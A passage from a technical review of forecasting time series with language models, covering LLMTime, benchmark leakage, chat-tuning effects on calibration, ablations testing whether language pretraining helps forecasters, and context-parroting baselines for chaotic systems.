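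Gruver and colleagues compared GPT-3's forecasts on the Monash archive with published results for 12 other models. They report using 19 datasets, though their list has only 18. The third benchmark consisted of five datasets commonly used to test a transformer called Informer and its successors. Each dataset contains many variables, which LLMTime forecast one at a time. GPT-3 would have been too expensive for this, so they used only Llama 2.

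LLMTime ranked first or second by MAE on all three benchmarks. On the individual Informer datasets, it ranked anywhere from best to worst of all methods, and its relative performance fell slightly when the horizon grew from 96 to 192 steps.

The Darts benchmark suits LLMTime particularly well. Six of its eight series are short enough to fit into the context, which holds only about 300 observations. A neural network trained on one such series alone has very little data, and the baselines got much worse when Gruver and colleagues gave them only part of the history. The Darts baselines also don't include a seasonal naive forecast, so the results don't show how much better LLMTime is than repeating the last season.

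A later comparison was much less favourable to LLMTime. Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context and Few-Shots Learning for Forecasting Time Series Data*, report that Cao and Wang tested LLMTime with GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and found that ARIMA had a lower mean squared error on every dataset. On AirPassengers, a series of monthly airline passenger numbers, the errors were 2,442 for ARIMA and 10,381 for LLMTime. The square roots are about 49 and 102, so LLMTime's typical error was about twice as large. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier results, because Cao and Wang used a different model, and mean squared error gives large misses much more weight than MAE does. But it suggests that LLMTime's lead over classical methods depends on the model and the measure.

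### Benchmark leakage

AirPassengers is a standard example in statistics courses and software, so GPT-3 may well have seen the values it had to forecast. Gruver and colleagues argue that memorisation is unlikely because the training data would rarely contain numbers in LLMTime's unusual format, and most of these datasets don't appear often enough for a model to memorise them. The second argument is weak for a series as popular as AirPassengers.

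They also tested GPT-3 on three series recorded after its training data ended in September 2021: hourly traffic in Istanbul, the daily share price of the chip maker TSMC and daily electricity use in Turkey. GPT-3 predicted the last 30 observations of each series and matched or outperformed the baselines on all three, so it can forecast series it has never seen. But three series with one test period each are too few to estimate how much leakage raised the benchmark scores.

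*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of leakage, where the training data contains the outcomes, from cases where the input contains information that wasn't available at the time of the forecast, such as a news article from the following week. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) considers it essential to test models on data from after their training because of leakage.

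*Enhancing Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting in Off-the-Shelf LLMs via Noise Injection* (2025) describes two tests designed to avoid leakage. One uses new series generated at random from Gaussian processes, and the other uses stock market data from May to July 2025, which is later than the training data of all the models tested. Stock prices are a weak test of which model is better at finding patterns, though, because the naive baseline is so hard to beat on them.

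### Why chat models did worse

Among the GPT-3 and Llama models trained only to predict text, those with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, also made better forecasts. But GPT-4, which was much better than GPT-3 on general tasks, had a significantly worse CRPS on the Darts series.

Gruver and colleagues suggest several reasons. GPT-4's tokenizer merges digits, and adding spaces doesn't reliably prevent this. OpenAI didn't provide GPT-4's token probabilities, so the researchers couldn't tune the settings to each series. GPT-4 is also designed for conversation, and without explicit instructions it would comment on the numbers instead of continuing them.

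The remaining reason is poor calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, its 80 per cent intervals contain the outcome about 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. This is known to harm calibration when models answer questions. Training a model only to predict text directly rewards accurate probabilities, but training it on people's preferences between answers does not do so for the numbers in a forecast.

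Llama 2 allows a cleaner comparison because Meta released a chat version of every size, with the same tokenizer. The chat versions usually had markedly larger errors than the originals, so chat training probably does harm forecasts. GPT-4 also did considerably better than GPT-3 on noiseless artificial series, apart from some erratic or unreadable output. This supports the same explanation, because it shows that GPT-4 could at least find and continue patterns. These models date from 2023, and companies have since changed their training methods a great deal.

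### Simple rules, repetition and addition

Gruver and colleagues argue that a model trained on text can forecast a series such as electricity use because language models assign higher probability to continuations that follow simple rules, and many time series largely follow such rules. Seasonal patterns repeat, and language models are prone to repetition. After 4.2, 8.6, 1.0, 4.2, 8.6, a model can predict 1.0 without any arithmetic, and an induction head could do this by copying. A linear trend requires adding a constant at each step, and exponential growth requires multiplying by a constant.

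One test of the preference for simple rules used the function $x+\cos(x)$, a wave around a rising line, with random noise added. A program fitted formulas of different lengths to the first 140 steps. The shortest was roughly $x+0.37$, which leaves out the wave. The longest were made of nested sines and cosines that partly fitted the noise. GPT-3 gave the highest likelihood to a formula that balanced accuracy and simplicity.

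This result fits their explanation but is weak evidence for it. A formula that captures the wave without fitting the noise should also produce the most accurate continuation, so any good forecaster would favour it, even without a preference for simplicity. To isolate that preference, they would need a case where two formulas fit the known data equally well and the true continuation follows the more complex one.

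GPT-3 had more trouble when it had to combine patterns. Suppose a series rises by $c$ per step and also has a seasonal pattern of length $T$. Then

$$x_t=x_{t-T}+cT ,$$

so the model has to look up the value from one season ago and add the growth since then. In 10, 12, 11, 13, 15, 14, 16, 18, the pattern has length 3 and each cycle is 3 higher than the last, so the next value is $14+3=17$. No number occurs twice, which means that copying alone fails. Gruver and colleagues point out that a model may be able to copy in one forward pass and add in one forward pass without being able to do both in the same pass.

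GPT-3 continued a sine wave multiplied by a linear function well, but had trouble with exponential growth and with a linear function plus a cosine. In the cosine case, it gave the correct continuation a high likelihood but still produced poor samples. GPT-4 combined patterns more reliably.

They also tested whether GPT-4 could name the function behind a series. The prompt contained a short program with 11 candidate functions and the values produced by one of them. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 did much better than chance overall but failed in all 20 trials for three of the functions. In one example, it described a series with a peak and a valley and then chose the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that has neither. GPT-4 was better at continuing such series than at naming them, a mismatch similar to the one between how Claude explained adding 36 and 59 and how it calculated the sum.

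### Learning the rules of simulated systems

With real data, researchers see only one outcome per step, so they can't tell whether a model gave that outcome the right probability. In *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems* (2024), Liu, Boullé and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating systems whose rules they knew. They gave the simulated series, of up to about 1,000 steps, to Llama 2 13B without instructions and compared its probabilities for the next value with the true ones.

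The simplest systems were Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. A chain with four states has a table of 16 transition probabilities, which Liu and colleagues drew at random for each chain. They wrote each state as a single digit. To get the model's estimate of the next-state probabilities, they rescaled its probabilities for the four permitted digits to add up to 1.

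Values from continuous systems need several digits. Liu and colleagues rescaled each series to between 1.50 and 8.50, so every value had exactly three digits. If the next value in the text is 4.72, a single run gives the probabilities for the first digit, for the second digit after 4 and for the third digit after 47. It doesn't show how the model would divide the probability of a first digit of 5 among the values that start with 5. To find that out, the researchers have to replace the 4 with a 5 and run the model again. The full distribution takes 100 such queries per value. Their algorithm, Hierarchy-PDF, reuses the computations these queries share and examines only the most probable regions in detail.

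They measured the difference between the true distribution $p$ and the model's distribution $\tilde p$ with the Bhattacharyya distance,

$$D_B(p,\tilde p)=-\ln\int\sqrt{p(x)\,\tilde p(x)}\,dx ,$$

which is zero when the two are identical. For two states, the integral becomes a sum. If the true probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5 and the model gives 0.8 and 0.2, the distance is $-\ln(\sqrt{0.4}+\sqrt{0.1})\approx0.05$. For systems without randomness, they used the squared difference between the true value and the mean of the model's distribution.

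One of the more demanding systems was a noisy version of the logistic map, a simple model of population growth:

$$x_{t+1}=f(x_t+\varepsilon_t),\qquad f(x)=3.9\,x(1-x).$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is a small random disturbance. The function is flat at $x=0.5$, so a disturbance there hardly changes the next value. At $x=0.1$, the slope is 3.12, so the same disturbance is about three times as large one step later. An accurate forecaster must therefore predict a different mean and spread for every state. Llama's distributions matched both closely. However, Liu and colleagues obtained the reported spreads by narrowing the model's distributions with a temperature of 0.7, which they chose because it gave the best match.

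They also tested the logistic map without noise, one coordinate of the Lorenz system (a simple chaotic model of atmospheric convection) and two kinds of random walk. Predicting the Lorenz system from one coordinate requires several earlier values, because a single value doesn't determine the next. The model's predictions still improved as the context grew.

Liu and colleagues compared Llama with simple methods that learn from the same data. For the Markov chains, they used a bigram model, which counts how often each state follows each other state. This model has an advantage because it assumes from the start that only the current state matters. As the context grew, Llama's error fell similarly to the bigram model's, whereas a unigram model, which ignores the current state, can't learn the transitions. For the noisy logistic map, they used autoregressive models, which predict each value from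 the one before. The better one was a small neural network, trained anew for each context length and designed to output a normal distribution. Llama had to infer the shape of the distribution from the data, but it still outperformed the network when the context was long.

In most systems, the error followed a power law,

$$L(D)=\left(\frac{D}{D_c}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $D$ is the number of steps in the context, $D_c$ is a constant and $\alpha$ is negative. If $\alpha$ were −0.5, four times as many steps would halve the error. Similar laws describe how language models improve with more training data, but here all the improvement comes from the context. For the two random walks, the error stopped falling after about 100 steps. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because random walks keep drifting into new ranges, which makes older values less useful.

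The exponent also varies between systems that don't drift. Zekri, Benechehab and Redko (2024), in *Can LLMs predict the convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent?*, tested two-state Markov chains and found that the exponent depended on how quickly a chain forgets its starting state. The model apparently learned the slower chains more easily. The power law is an empirical pattern with no single exponent, and explaining it requires knowing how the model uses its context.

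Leakage is much less of a concern for these experiments, because the series were newly simulated. But the tests cover only forecasts one step ahead. In a chaotic system, small errors grow quickly, so an accurate next value doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast 50 steps ahead. For chains with nine or more states, the error hardly fell with longer contexts, even in Llama 2 70B. Most of the systems also followed one fixed rule throughout, which real series such as sales often don't.

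### Current language models against time-series models

Most specialized forecasting models that compete with language models are now time-series foundation models, such as Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM. They are trained on many time series so that they can forecast new ones without further training. Early evidence that they forecast better than language models from past numbers alone has held up as language models have become much stronger.

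*GIFT-Eval-CTX* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with four time-series foundation models on 10,000 tasks from 20 datasets. The table shows the errors of some of these methods relative to a seasonal naive forecast, which scores 1. The "hints" describe the future values.

| Method | Short horizon | Medium | Long | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
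| TimesFM-3 | 0.750 | 0.795 | 0.823 | 0.780 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.764 | 0.803 | 0.848 | 0.795 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.851 | 1.071 | 1.049 | 0.953 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.967 | 1.325 | 1.206 | 1.109 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with hints | 0.417 | 0.727 | 0.782 | 0.565 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with hints | 0.538 | 1.077 | 1.147 | 0.781 |
| MoiraiAgent with hints | 0.398 | 0.623 | 0.603 | 0.497 |

When given only the history, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than every time-series model at every horizon. Overall, GPT-5.6 Sol was only 5 per cent better than the seasonal naive forecast, and Claude Opus 4.8 was 11 per cent worse. Both beat the naive forecast only at short horizons.

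The language models lost even though two features of the benchmark should have helped them. Liu, Yan and colleagues included only periods for which leading time-series models had made large errors, so the gap may be larger on ordinary data. The series also come from GIFT-Eval, a benchmark published in 2024, so the language models may have seen some of the outcomes in training. A comparison on series recorded after all the models were trained would give a better estimate of the gap.

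Other comparisons are smaller or less clear. Gopali and colleagues tested OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on sensor data from a water treatment plant. TimesFM had the lowest error, though o4-mini also did well. *TimeBraid* (2026) reports results for five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and five time-series foundation models on four datasets. On power-grid data, every time-series model had a lower error than every language model. The language models all had lower errors than the time-series models on measurements from computer-controlled laboratory devices. On retail and hospital data, the two groups' errors overlapped.

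Language models do better when the future depends on other quantities whose values are known in advance. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) uses simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. Each task shows how a target, such as a computer's workload, responded to changes in other variables, then describes a new change and requires a forecast of the response. Claude Opus 4.8's error was 72.5 per cent lower than that of repeating the last value, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 70 per cent lower, compared with 61 to 65 per cent for the best time-series models. That baseline is easy to beat here because it ignores the new change. The tasks were newly generated, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. All the models did much worse when the variables went outside their range in the history.

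It is also unclear how sensitive language models are to small changes in the input. Xu and colleagues cite one study in which adding noise to the numbers improved forecasts and another in which small disturbances made them much worse. They conclude that current evidence doesn't establish that language models extrapolate numbers more accurately than specialised models. They treat LLMTime as the simplest of many ways to forecast with a language model. Many newer systems have a language model choose tools or revise forecasts from other models. Others train a language model further on time series, though researchers dispute whether what it learned from text helps.

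### Does text improve the forecast?

Unlike most time-series models, a language model can use written information in a forecast, such as a notice that a road will close next week. On the GIFT-Eval-CTX benchmark, textual hints cut GPT-5.6 Sol's error by 41 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8's by 30 per cent. MoiraiAgent, which combines GPT-5.6 Sol with a time-series model and a tool for running code, did better still. Both MoiraiAgent and the benchmark come from Salesforce.

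Another system wrote the hints after looking at the true future, so these gains don't estimate what text would add in practice. The hints include the lowest and highest future values, the trend, and the timing and size of temporary changes. Liu, Yan and colleagues did this deliberately, to test only whether a model can turn correct information into correct numbers. Both language models can do so to a considerable extent, but even with the hints, Claude Opus 4.8 was worse than the seasonal naive forecast at medium and long horizons.

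*Overcoming the Modality Gap in Context-Aided Forecasting* (2026) cites a finding that text helps most when it contains information that can't be inferred from the series, such as future events. Some benchmarks guarantee that the text contains such information. *TSFM Meets LLM* (2026) points out that in Context is Key, a widely used benchmark, the text is the main source of information and the history is deliberately insufficient. A model that needs text to solve such tasks may gain much less from it on ordinary series, where the text is noisy and the history already contains a lot of information about the future.

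Text can also help with more realistic data. *LEAF* (2026) describes a regularly updated benchmark on which commercial language models given text about events predicted trends in weather, electricity and stock prices more accurately than baselines that used only past values. But on the benchmark in *Beyond Numerical Time Series* (2026), which supplies text and images along with the numbers, an older version of TimesFM still came second overall.

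In practice, someone also has to find the relevant text. *Dr-CiK* (2026) reports that a forecaster based on Gemini had about half as much error when given the correct background information as when given no text. When it was given evidence collected by the best available research agent, a program that searches for sources by itself, its error was statistically indistinguishable from that with no text.

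## Does training on language help with time-series forecasting?

Unlike LLMTime, many later systems build a language model into a larger network and train at least part of that network on time series. Their designers hope that what the model learned about sequences from text will help it forecast series such as electricity use or road traffic. The most direct test is to remove the language model and see whether the forecasts get worse.

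### How a language model becomes part of a forecaster

These systems usually cut the series into patches, which are short stretches of consecutive values. A typical system takes in the last 512 values in patches of 32. An encoder, often very small, turns each patch into a vector of the same length as the language model's token vectors. The patch vectors $X$ go through the language model, sometimes along with the vectors of a text prompt $Z$, and a decoder turns the output $h$ into all the forecast values at once:

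$$X=f_{\text{enc}}(\text{patches}),\qquad h=f_{\text{LM}}(Z,X),\qquad \hat{y}=f_{\text{dec}}(h).$$

LLMTime would need about 2,000 tokens for the same history, at three digits and a comma per value. But the more important difference is that in LLMTime, only the language model could produce a good forecast. A patch-based system also has an encoder and decoder that learn from time series, and these might produce the forecast by themselves while the language model adds nothing. Rezaee (2026), in *The Illusion of Replacement*, a review of language models in specialised fields, argues that one such system, Time-LLM, doesn't do its main computation through language tokens, so removing the language should leave it largely intact.

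### Removing the language model

*Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (Tan, Merrill and colleagues, 2024) tested three popular systems. Time-LLM expresses each patch as a mixture of word vectors and passes the result to a LLaMA model whose weights are frozen. OneFitsAll uses GPT-2 and trains only its position vectors and normalisation layers, leaving the attention heads and MLPs unchanged. CALF also uses GPT-2, but treats each variable as a token instead of each patch, and trains small corrections to the weights.

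The researchers made three altered versions of each system, one without the language model, one with a single attention layer in its place, and one with a single transformer block in its place. They started the replacements from random weights and trained them along with the rest of the system. The 13 datasets included weather, traffic, exchange rates, influenza cases and cash withdrawals.

With two error measures, MAE and mean squared error (MSE), this gave 26 comparisons per system. At least one altered version beat Time-LLM in all 26, CALF in 22 and OneFitsAll in 19. But each comparison included three altered versions and only one original, so if all four were equally good, an altered version would come first in about three quarters of the comparisons, or 19.5 of 26. The OneFitsAll result is therefore consistent with the language model making no difference, while the other two results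 suggest that it did some harm.

Each original model is more fairly compared only with the version in which the language model was removed and not replaced. Across the eight standard datasets, CALF without its language model had a lower MAE than the original on six, a higher one on one and tied on one. Time-LLM did better without its language model on four and worse on four, while OneFitsAll did better without it on three, worse on four and tied on one. Many of the differences are tiny. On one of the electricity datasets, for instance, OneFitsAll had an MAE of 0.420 with GPT-2 and 0.422 without it, and the confidence intervals overlapped substantially.

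One of the larger differences was on the weather data, where removing GPT-2 raised OneFitsAll's error from 0.254 to 0.272. Replacing GPT-2 with a single attention layer that had never been trained on text gave an error of 0.256. The system apparently needs some component that relates the patches to each other, but a small one trained only on the weather data works almost as well as GPT-2.

The case against Time-LLM is weaker than the 26 out of 26 result suggests. Tan and colleagues used the original code and settings, but their copy of the system did worse than its developers had reported. On the influenza data, its MSE was 2.017, compared with the 1.435 they reported. The developers' MSE is lower than that of every altered version on six of the eight standard datasets. But the altered versions might also have improved under the conditions that produced the developers' figures, so it is unclear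 which would do better.

The difference in size and speed is much clearer. CALF has 180 million parameters with its language model and 8 million without it. Across the three systems, the simpler versions cut training and forecasting time by up to a factor of about a thousand. Tan and colleagues also report that pretrained language models did no better than ones with random initial weights, and didn't help even when only 10 per cent of the training data was available. Shuffling the input series made no appreciable difference, which they take as a sign that the models' ability to process word order had not transferred.

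### Training on many datasets at once

In these experiments, each system learned from one dataset and forecast later values of the same dataset. Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, object that this setup does little to test what a language model can transfer. They trained their own system on 55 datasets together and kept seven more for testing, with over 8 billion observations in total. They also used all of GPT-2's layers, whereas earlier systems often used only some. They tested the system on held-out parts of ten of the training datasets and on all seven unseen ones, at horizons from 96 to 720 steps.

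They built the system in two designs. In the first, which they call pre-alignment, an attention layer expresses the patches in terms of GPT-2's word vectors, and GPT-2 stays frozen. In the second, post-alignment, the patches go straight to GPT-2, which is fine-tuned on the time series along with the rest of the system. For each design, they compared the pretrained GPT-2 with a GPT-2 that started from random weights and with a version that had no language model.

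In the frozen design, the pretrained version had the lowest error on 6 of the 10 familiar datasets and 6 of the 7 unseen ones. In the fine-tuned design, it had the lowest error on 7 of the familiar datasets and 5 of the unseen ones. The table shows each version's MSE, averaged over the datasets.

| Design | Datasets | Pretrained | Random weights | No language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Familiar | 0.471 | 0.575 | 0.493 |
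| Frozen | Unseen | 0.524 | 0.820 | 0.761 |
| Fine-tuned | Familiar | 0.491 | 0.543 | 0.577 |
| Fine-tuned | Unseen | 0.548 | 0.609 | 0.694 |

Qiu and colleagues cite the gap between pretrained and random weights as evidence that knowledge from text helps, but the random network is a poor control in the frozen design. Training can't change its weights, so it scrambles the patches in a fixed way and the decoder has to use the scrambled output. On all 17 datasets, this version had a higher MAE than the version with no language model. The gap therefore shows that pretrained weights are less harmful than random ones, but not that they improve forecasts.

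In the frozen design, the relevant comparison is between the system with the pretrained model and the system without it. On the ten familiar datasets, GPT-2 lowered the average error by 4 per cent, though the system did better without it on four of them. On the seven unseen datasets, it lowered the average error by 31 per cent, but two of them, Wind and NASDAQ, account for 94 per cent of that improvement. On the other five, the average error fell by only 5 per cent.

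The NASDAQ result is also less reliable than the others. The dataset has only 1,244 time steps, and each test window uses 1,232 of them (512 past values and a horizon of 720), so only 13 windows fit, and they overlap almost completely. All the experiments used a single random seed, so it is hard to know how much the smaller differences would vary between training runs.

The fine-tuned design tests pretraining better because the random network is also trained. On unseen datasets, adding a GPT-2 with random initial weights lowered the average error from 0.694 to 0.609, and starting from pretrained weights lowered it to 0.548. About 42 per cent of the total improvement therefore came from pretraining on text, and the rest came from adding a large trainable network. Without the Wind dataset, the share due to text falls to about 15 per cent.

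How the system encodes a series can matter as much as the language model does. On familiar datasets, the frozen design without GPT-2 had almost the same average error (0.493) as the fine-tuned design with pretrained GPT-2 (0.491). On unseen datasets, the frozen design without GPT-2 did about as well as Moirai, a time-series foundation model, though slightly worse than the original Chronos. With pretrained GPT-2, the frozen design outperformed both on average.

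### When the language model seems to help

Qiu and colleagues found that pretraining helped most on series whose distribution shifts over time. In artificial series with a controlled amount of drift, GPT-2's advantage grew as the drift increased, while changes in seasonality or trend had little effect on it. This may explain why a language model helps so little on electricity and traffic data, which largely repeat by day and week.

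They also added a router, a small component that learns to send each patch either through the language model or around it. In the frozen design, it sent 14 to 21 per cent of patches through GPT-2 on the four familiar datasets where the system did better without GPT-2, and 59 to 73 per cent on the other six. This agreement is reassuring but not surprising, since the router was trained to lower the error on these same datasets.

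The router's choices were less dependable on unseen datasets. On ZafNoo, a dataset of sap flow in plants, it sent 78 per cent of patches through GPT-2, although the system had a lower error without a language model. At best, the router shows where GPT-2 is useful, not what GPT-2 computes from the patches.

A stronger language model didn't reliably help. Qiu and colleagues replaced GPT-2 with two much newer Qwen3 models. On unseen datasets, both did slightly worse than GPT-2 in the frozen design and slightly better in the fine-tuned one. If the improvement came mainly from general knowledge learned from text, the newer models should have had a clear advantage. Qiu and colleagues suggest that larger models may be harder to adapt to numbers, which is possible but would need its own test.

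### What the text prompts contribute

The system also gives GPT-2 a written prompt with each series. The prompt describes the dataset, for example as hourly road occupancy from highway sensors, and states the minimum, maximum and median of the last 512 values. The system rescales every series before encoding it, so the prompt provides information about the original level that the patches no longer contain.

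Leaving out the prompts raised the frozen design's average error on unseen datasets from 0.524 to 0.673, which is 63 per cent of the way to the error with no language model. On familiar datasets, the error rose from 0.471 to 0.488, only slightly below the 0.493 without GPT-2. The fine-tuned design lost a little over half of its advantage on unseen datasets. If the model had learned to expect prompts in training, their absence at test time may account for some of the increase.

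The version without a language model presumably can't use the prompt, because it has no component that processes text. The main comparison therefore tests the combined effect of GPT-2 and the extra information in the prompt. The three statistics and the dataset label could instead enter the encoder as numbers. If the version without GPT-2 did much better with those numbers, the prompts would have helped mainly by supplying data. Otherwise, the case that language contributes would be stronger.

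### Curves hidden in text

*LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (Roger, Legate and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation for why training on text might help. Text contains repetition, trends and long-range dependencies, so a model trained on it may already have activations that vary in the way time series do. Training on time series would then mostly involve finding and using these activation patterns.

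To test this, they ran 1,920 passages from Wikipedia, each 512 tokens long, through Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters. They joined the activations from all 28 layers into one vector $h_t$ of 28,672 numbers per token, and trained a linear map

$$\hat{y}_t=w^{\top}h_t+b$$

that turns each token into a single number and each passage into a curve. The passages had no matching time series. Instead, the training repeatedly looked for a real series similar to each curve and adjusted the map to bring the curve closer to it. A penalty kept all the curves from having the same shape.

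On 1,000 new passages, the average MSE between a curve and the most similar of 10,000 real series was 0.72. Because the researchers had standardised both to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, this can be converted into a correlation $r$ with

$$\mathrm{MSE}=2(1-r).$$

An MSE of 0.72 corresponds to a correlation of 0.64, a moderate resemblance that is easier to achieve by choosing the best of 10,000 candidates.

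The controls show that both the training and the text matter. When a network with random weights processed the passages, the 54 best matches had an average MSE of 0.721, compared with 0.350 for the pretrained model. When the pretrained model processed random tokens, nearly all the curves had the same shape and matched only 4 different real series, compared with 686 for real text. Roger and colleagues report 54 different matches for random weights, but an appendix gives errors for the best 200, so the count of 54 is doubtful.

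These results show that a linear map can turn a model's activations on ordinary text into curves that look like time series. But the model was given no time series in this experiment, so the results can't show how it would process one. A trained model's activations change with the text, for example when a passage moves from one topic to another. With 28,672 values to combine at each token, a linear map may well find a combination that rises or falls with these changes.

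Roger and colleagues then used the text curves to forecast 500 real series. They compared the first half of each series with the first halves of 10,000 text curves, found the most similar one, and used the rest of that curve as the forecast. The average MSE was 1.91, compared with 2.27 for repeating the last value. The text curves had the lower error in only 37 per cent of cases, but in those cases their error was typically about a quarter of that from repeating the last value.

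Repeating the last value is a weak baseline here. If the researchers standardised these series over their whole length, as they did in the first experiment, an unrelated curve would have an average MSE of roughly 2 and a flat line at the mean would have about 1, so a score of 1.91 would be hardly better than picking a curve at random. A more informative comparison would run the same search over 10,000 artificial curves, such as random walks, to see whether the curves from text carry any extra information about how series continue.

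### A head start in training

The stronger evidence in the study comes from training Qwen3-0.6B to forecast. The researchers divided the range of values into 1,024 bins and gave each bin its own token, instead of using patches. They trained one copy from its pretrained weights and another from random weights, then repeated this with several restrictions on which weights could change.

When all weights were trained, the model with random initial weights needed 6.8 times as many training steps as the pretrained model to reach the same error. The factor was still 5.2 when only small corrections to the pretrained model's attention layers were trained. After 128 steps of full training, the CRPS for forecasts one step ahead was 49.5 for the pretrained model and 151.8 for the randomly initialized one. With full training, the pretrained model also had a lower error for forecasts 64 steps ahead, but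 in two of the four set-ups the errors were practically equal.

The advantage had disappeared by step 4,096, when both versions had similar errors in every set-up. Roger and colleagues conclude that pretrained weights speed up training rather than change the final solution. After training, the two versions also represented simple waves very similarly, apart from rotation and scaling. So the model can learn what it needs for these forecasts without pretraining on text.

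It is less clear why starting from pretrained weights helps. With pretrained weights, different training series called for similar changes to the model from the first step, while with random weights the changes had little in common for the first 64 to 256 steps. Roger and colleagues acknowledge that this difference could partly reflect simple statistics of the weights, such as their typical size, rather than anything the model learned about sequences.

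One experiment comes closer to identifying a mechanism. The researchers trained only the input and output layers, leaving the 28 transformer layers as they were after training on text, and then ablated each attention head and MLP. Ablating one head together with the MLP in the same early layer raised the loss on periodic series by 15.5, about 50 per cent more than the sum of their separate effects, but raised the loss on non-periodic series by only 2.4. Some components learned from text are therefore necessary for forecasting periodic series in this version.

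When the researchers removed the five most important components from the original language model, its loss on Wikipedia text rose by 4.53, which means the probability of the right token typically fell by a factor of about 90. Such a large increase suggests that some of these components do basic processing that almost any input requires, so they aren't necessarily a circuit for periodicity. Roger and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and it doesn't show how the components turn past values into a forecast.

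They also looked for features that respond to both text and time series. One is active for series with sudden jumps and for passages full of measurements, and another is active for volatile series and accounts of tropical storms. These pairings are suggestive, but the researchers chose them as the clearest examples and didn't test whether the forecasts depend on the features.

### What would settle the question

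The studies' results differ less than their conclusions do. Tan and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues both tested on seven standard datasets: four from electricity transformers, plus weather, traffic and electricity use. Qiu and colleagues' frozen design did better without GPT-2 on four of the seven and better with it on the other three. That is close to what Tan and colleagues found, even though Qiu and colleagues trained on far more data. Roger and colleagues' finding that random weights catch up with pretrained ones also fits Tan and colleagues' report that pretrained weights gave no lasting advantage.

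The main open question is whether training on text improves forecasts for unseen datasets once the alternatives have had enough training. Qiu and colleagues' results suggest that it might, but the prompts or the larger network could also explain those results. Roger and colleagues' results suggest that some of the advantage could disappear with longer training, but they tested on held-out windows from the same collection they trained on.

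An experiment to decide whether training on language helps would train five versions of one system on the same large collection of time series until none improved further. Three versions would use GPT-2: one with its pretrained weights, one starting from random weights, and one with the pretrained weights shuffled within each matrix. Shuffling preserves the typical size of the weights but destroys what the model learned from text. The fourth version would replace GPT-2 with the small transformer block that Tan and colleagues used, and the fifth would have nothing in its place. The experiment should give all five versions the statistics from the prompts as plain numbers and train each with several random seeds.

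The test series should come from new sources, and the models' errors should be compared with those of a naive forecast. If the pretrained GPT-2 still had clearly lower errors than all the others, training on text would have contributed something that training on time series did not. If the shuffled version learned just as quickly as the pretrained one, the speed would have little to do with language. If the small transformer block did equally well on unseen series, there would be no reason to use the language model.

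## Do forecasting transformers copy the past or estimate the dynamics?

Most time series contain stretches that resemble each other, so a transformer can forecast by finding an earlier stretch similar to the latest one and copying what came after it. It could also use the context to estimate the dynamics, the rule by which one state of the system leads to the next. Researchers have proposed both methods as explanations of how transformers forecast. Either can produce accurate forecasts, so accuracy alone doesn't show which one a transformer uses.

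### Context parroting

Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context Parroting*, turned copying into a simple algorithm that needs no training. They had noticed in earlier work that Chronos often seemed to forecast chaotic systems by copying. The algorithm takes the last $D$ values of the context, called the motif, and finds the earlier, non-overlapping stretch of $D$ values with the smallest Euclidean distance from it (the square root of the summed squared differences). It then copies everything after that stretch, up to the end of the context, and repeats the copy until the forecast is long enough.

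In the sequence 1 3 2 5 1 3 2, with $D=2$, the motif is "3 2". The earlier stretches are "1 3", "3 2", "2 5" and "5 1", at distances of about 2.2, 0, 3.2 and 2.2 from the motif. The values after the exact match are 5 1 3 2, so these are the forecast. A longer forecast would keep repeating these four values.

An induction head also copies what followed an earlier match, but a basic one matches only a single token, which must recur exactly. Parroting compares several values at once and accepts the closest match. This matters for measurements because the same value may never occur twice.

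Zhang and Gilpin tested the algorithm on 135 chaotic systems from a public collection, which includes models from neuroscience, climate science and astrophysics. Each system has three to six variables, and they forecast one variable at a time. For each system they used 20 random starting points, a context of 512 values and a forecast of 300. Errors grow faster in some chaotic systems than in others, so they spaced the values at 30 per Lyapunov time, the time in which a small error grows by a factor of about 2.7. The forecasts therefore cover ten Lyapunov times, enough for a small error to grow about 22,000-fold.

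The researchers compared copying with five time-series foundation models (Chronos, its variant Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM-2.0, Time-MoE and Moirai-2.0) and with DynaMix, a recurrent network trained on chaotic systems. Copying had a lower forecast error than all six. Its forecasts also came closest to the true long-run distribution of states, and it used about a millionth of the computation that Chronos did. The table shows how long, in Lyapunov times, some of these methods' forecasts stayed accurate when the researchers added a little noise to the data.

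| Method | 0.1 per cent noise | 10 per cent noise |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 2.17 | 1.04 |
| Chronos | 1.68 | 0.89 |
| TimesFM-2.0 | 1.07 | 0.89 |
| Time-MoE | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.79 | 0.71 |

TimesFM, Time-MoE and Chronos-Bolt tended to underestimate the oscillations, and their forecasts often drifted quickly to the mean. For TimesFM and Time-MoE, Zhang and Gilpin attribute this to training on squared error. Suppose the next value is equally likely to be 1 or −1. A forecast of 0 always has a squared error of 1, while a forecast of 1 has a squared error of 0 or 4 with equal probability, which averages 2. A model trained on squared error therefore learns to predict the mean when the next value is uncertain. Chronos learns to assign probabilities to binned values, much as a language model does to tokens, so its training doesn't favor the mean in this way.

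The main error measure is especially harsh on this drift. At each step it is

$$200\,\frac{|x-\hat{x}|}{|x|+|\hat{x}|},$$

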